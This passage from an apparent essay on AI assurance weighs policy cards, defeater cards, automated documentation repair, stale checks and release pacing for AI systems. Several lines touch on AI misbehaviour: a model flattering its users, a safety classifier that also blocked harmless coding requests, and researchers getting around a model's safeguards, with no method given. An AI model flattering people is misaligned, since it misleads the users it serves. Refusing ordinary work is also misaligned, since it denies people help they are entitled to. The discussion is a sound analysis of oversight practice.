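Zhao also gives rules for combining claims, and these are less convincing. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. But suppose the pair is right only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs. The pair could then score as low as

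$$0.8 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.4$$

Testing the combined system is safer, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed. Zhao's prototype blocked releases that broke a preset policy, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that it reduces harm.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) applies a similar idea to the rules for AI agents. It proposes a file that states who may do what, under which conditions, and whether the system should allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. A card for the Coda skill could deny every deletion that lacks the user's confirmation. Each card has a version number, and each exception needs a named approver and a time limit. Cards can also carry an expiry date, which is a simple defence against outdated controls because somebody has to review an expired card, while an outdated paragraph in a system card can stay there for years.

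A program checks each card for errors, such as a rule that requires evidence nobody is recording. It checks only the card, so a card can pass even if no software reads it or implements its controls. Mavračić writes that version numbers and automatic validation "prevent silent drift", but this is too optimistic unless the running system enforces the card. The proposal includes examples from finance, healthcare and defence, but Hong and colleagues' experiments with rules in code are better evidence for the general approach.

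The US government is applying a related method to cloud services. FedRAMP, its programme for vetting the cloud services that federal agencies use, has traditionally relied on long written descriptions of security controls. Under a newer scheme, FedRAMP 20x, providers use automated checks to show that their controls are working, and supply the results in machine-readable form. This suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether stored data is encrypted. AI companies have many such questions too, such as whether a filter is switched on for every route to the model, but it is much harder to automate a check for whether the model is flattering its users.

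### Writing down what would prove the argument wrong

Safety engineers use the word *defeater* for anything that would weaken or invalidate a safety claim. For example, unexpected turbulence higher up is a defeater for the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. The record covers who raised the doubt and why, which version and component it concerns, what the team did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt another review.

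For the infusion pump with a limit of 10 ml per hour, the card's defeater would be "unless a hospital uses a more concentrated solution", and its trigger would be any change to the drug settings. An engineer adding a stronger solution two years later would see the warning before changing anything. Boeing might have noted on a similar card that the rating for MCAS depended on pilots reacting within four seconds and on tests of the original, weaker design.

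The method takes little time because a team can write a card in plain language without special software, but the evidence for it is limited. Gohar and colleagues drew their 16 criteria from 46 papers and their own experience. They tried the cards on two cases but haven't yet tested them with users. The cards also can't cover a danger that nobody thought of.

### Repairing documents automatically

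Amazon has measured a more ambitious approach on one of its services, which analyses experiments comparing two versions of a product. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that answer users' support questions from the documentation alone. A human engineer answers the same questions. If the engineer supplies information the agents didn't have, the system records a gap in the documentation, and another agent drafts a correction for a person to approve.

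In 43 days the agents processed 499 support requests and found 92 gaps. More than 90% of the gaps were missing documentation rather than outdated documentation. After the repairs, Masoero had the agent answer 35 of the original questions again. AI judges that weren't told which answer was which preferred the new one 71% of the time. With so few questions, the true figure could be from 55% to 84%, and the test didn't cover new questions on the same subjects.

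The part of the system most like traceability used a list linking 18 packages of code to 21 documents, and was supposed to raise an alert when a code change made a document wrong. It recorded no gaps in 43 days. Perhaps no change made any document wrong, or perhaps the list was incomplete, since the tool doesn't check code that isn't on it. It would be easy to find out by making a harmless change that contradicts one of the documents and waiting for the alert.

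The agents drafted each correction in less than five minutes, but Masoero didn't measure how long people spent reviewing the drafts, so it is unclear whether the system saved work overall. The system also depends mainly on users noticing a problem and asking about it. Chatbot users rarely know that a safety filter exists, let alone that it has stopped working, so a developer couldn't rely on their questions to keep a system card accurate.

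### Automated checks go stale too

Each of these methods adds something new that can also go out of date. For example, engineers may add a new route to the model and forget to include it in the test that looks for missing filters. The test will still pass every day, and people may trust it more because it is automatic.

The aviation regulator EASA sensibly told the September conference that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output, but that otherwise the company should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. An AI company that relies on a program alone to determine whether each release is safe should therefore qualify that program. It could test the program with planted faults before each release, which takes a few minutes of computing time once somebody has written the test.

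Judging whether a requirement is right is much harder to automate. In another of Zhao's examples, a system that looks up documents to answer questions counts as "truthful" if its data is certified and its search finds the right document among the first five results more than 90% of the time. A system could meet both conditions and still misstate what the document says. The software would report the claim as valid because it could not detect that the definition leaves out whether the answer is accurate.

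Gohar and colleagues make the related criticism that existing systems for continuous assurance respond to triggers people chose in advance and don't handle changes in the context of use. If a chatbot's users start asking it for medical advice, every check on the code could pass even though the product now has different dangers. Somebody has to review the requirements periodically with such changes in mind. In the 40-control example, automation would free 60 hours per full re-check, and this review seems a good use of some of that time.

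### Should the pace of releases yield instead?

All of this assumes weekly or daily releases. The opposing view is that a company should change its system no faster than it can check the changes. EASA takes roughly this position, saying that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Both aviation regulators have also started with models that don't learn after installation. A change to the computer that runs the model requires a new impact analysis.

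The arithmetic gives this view some support. Suppose the company with 40 controls combines its 25 weekly changes into one release and re-checks every control once. That takes 80 hours a week, compared with 150 for checking three controls after each change. Checking the whole release also tests the changes together, which is how users will receive them. If the release fails a test because of a single change, engineers can find that change by repeatedly halving the list of suspects, which takes about five more runs of the test.

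Slower releases also delay repairs, so a fix that is ready on Monday may not reach users until Friday. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, an attacker could have used it until a better filter was in place. Zhao argues that slow certification would both hold companies back and manage AI's changing risks badly. This is a fair point about security fixes, but it is less persuasive for new features, whose absence rarely endangers anyone.

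Nolte and colleagues suggest a middle course for self-driving cars, whose developers can't foresee every situation on the road. Companies should monitor the cars in use, and reassess and update them when evidence shows the risk is higher than they thought. In severe cases, they write, a company with a good safety culture can ground the whole fleet until it has dealt with the problem. AI companies have the technical means to do the same, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed.

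A rollback helps only if the harm is visible and reversible. A slower pace is therefore most justified for systems that can kill people or do permanent damage before anyone notices, such as software that sets drug doses, agents that control door locks or payments, and new models that might help someone make a biological weapon. For these, a few weeks of checking is worth the delay. Lighter, continuous checks are easier to justify for products such as writing aids and internal search tools, where mistakes are usually minor and a company can undo a bad update in minutes.

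General chatbots don't fit either group well, because the same product suggests recipes and talks to people who are thinking about suicide. For them, it makes more sense to base the speed of release on the type of change than on the product. A company could release a stricter filter at once and check it afterwards, but wait for a full re-check before it loosens a filter, gives an agent new permissions or replaces the model. Under this rule, Anthropic's August update to Fable 5, which let more biology questions through, would have had to wait, while the July classifier could have gone out immediately. The July classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the rule would sometimes allow filters that block too much, but programmers can report this the same day.
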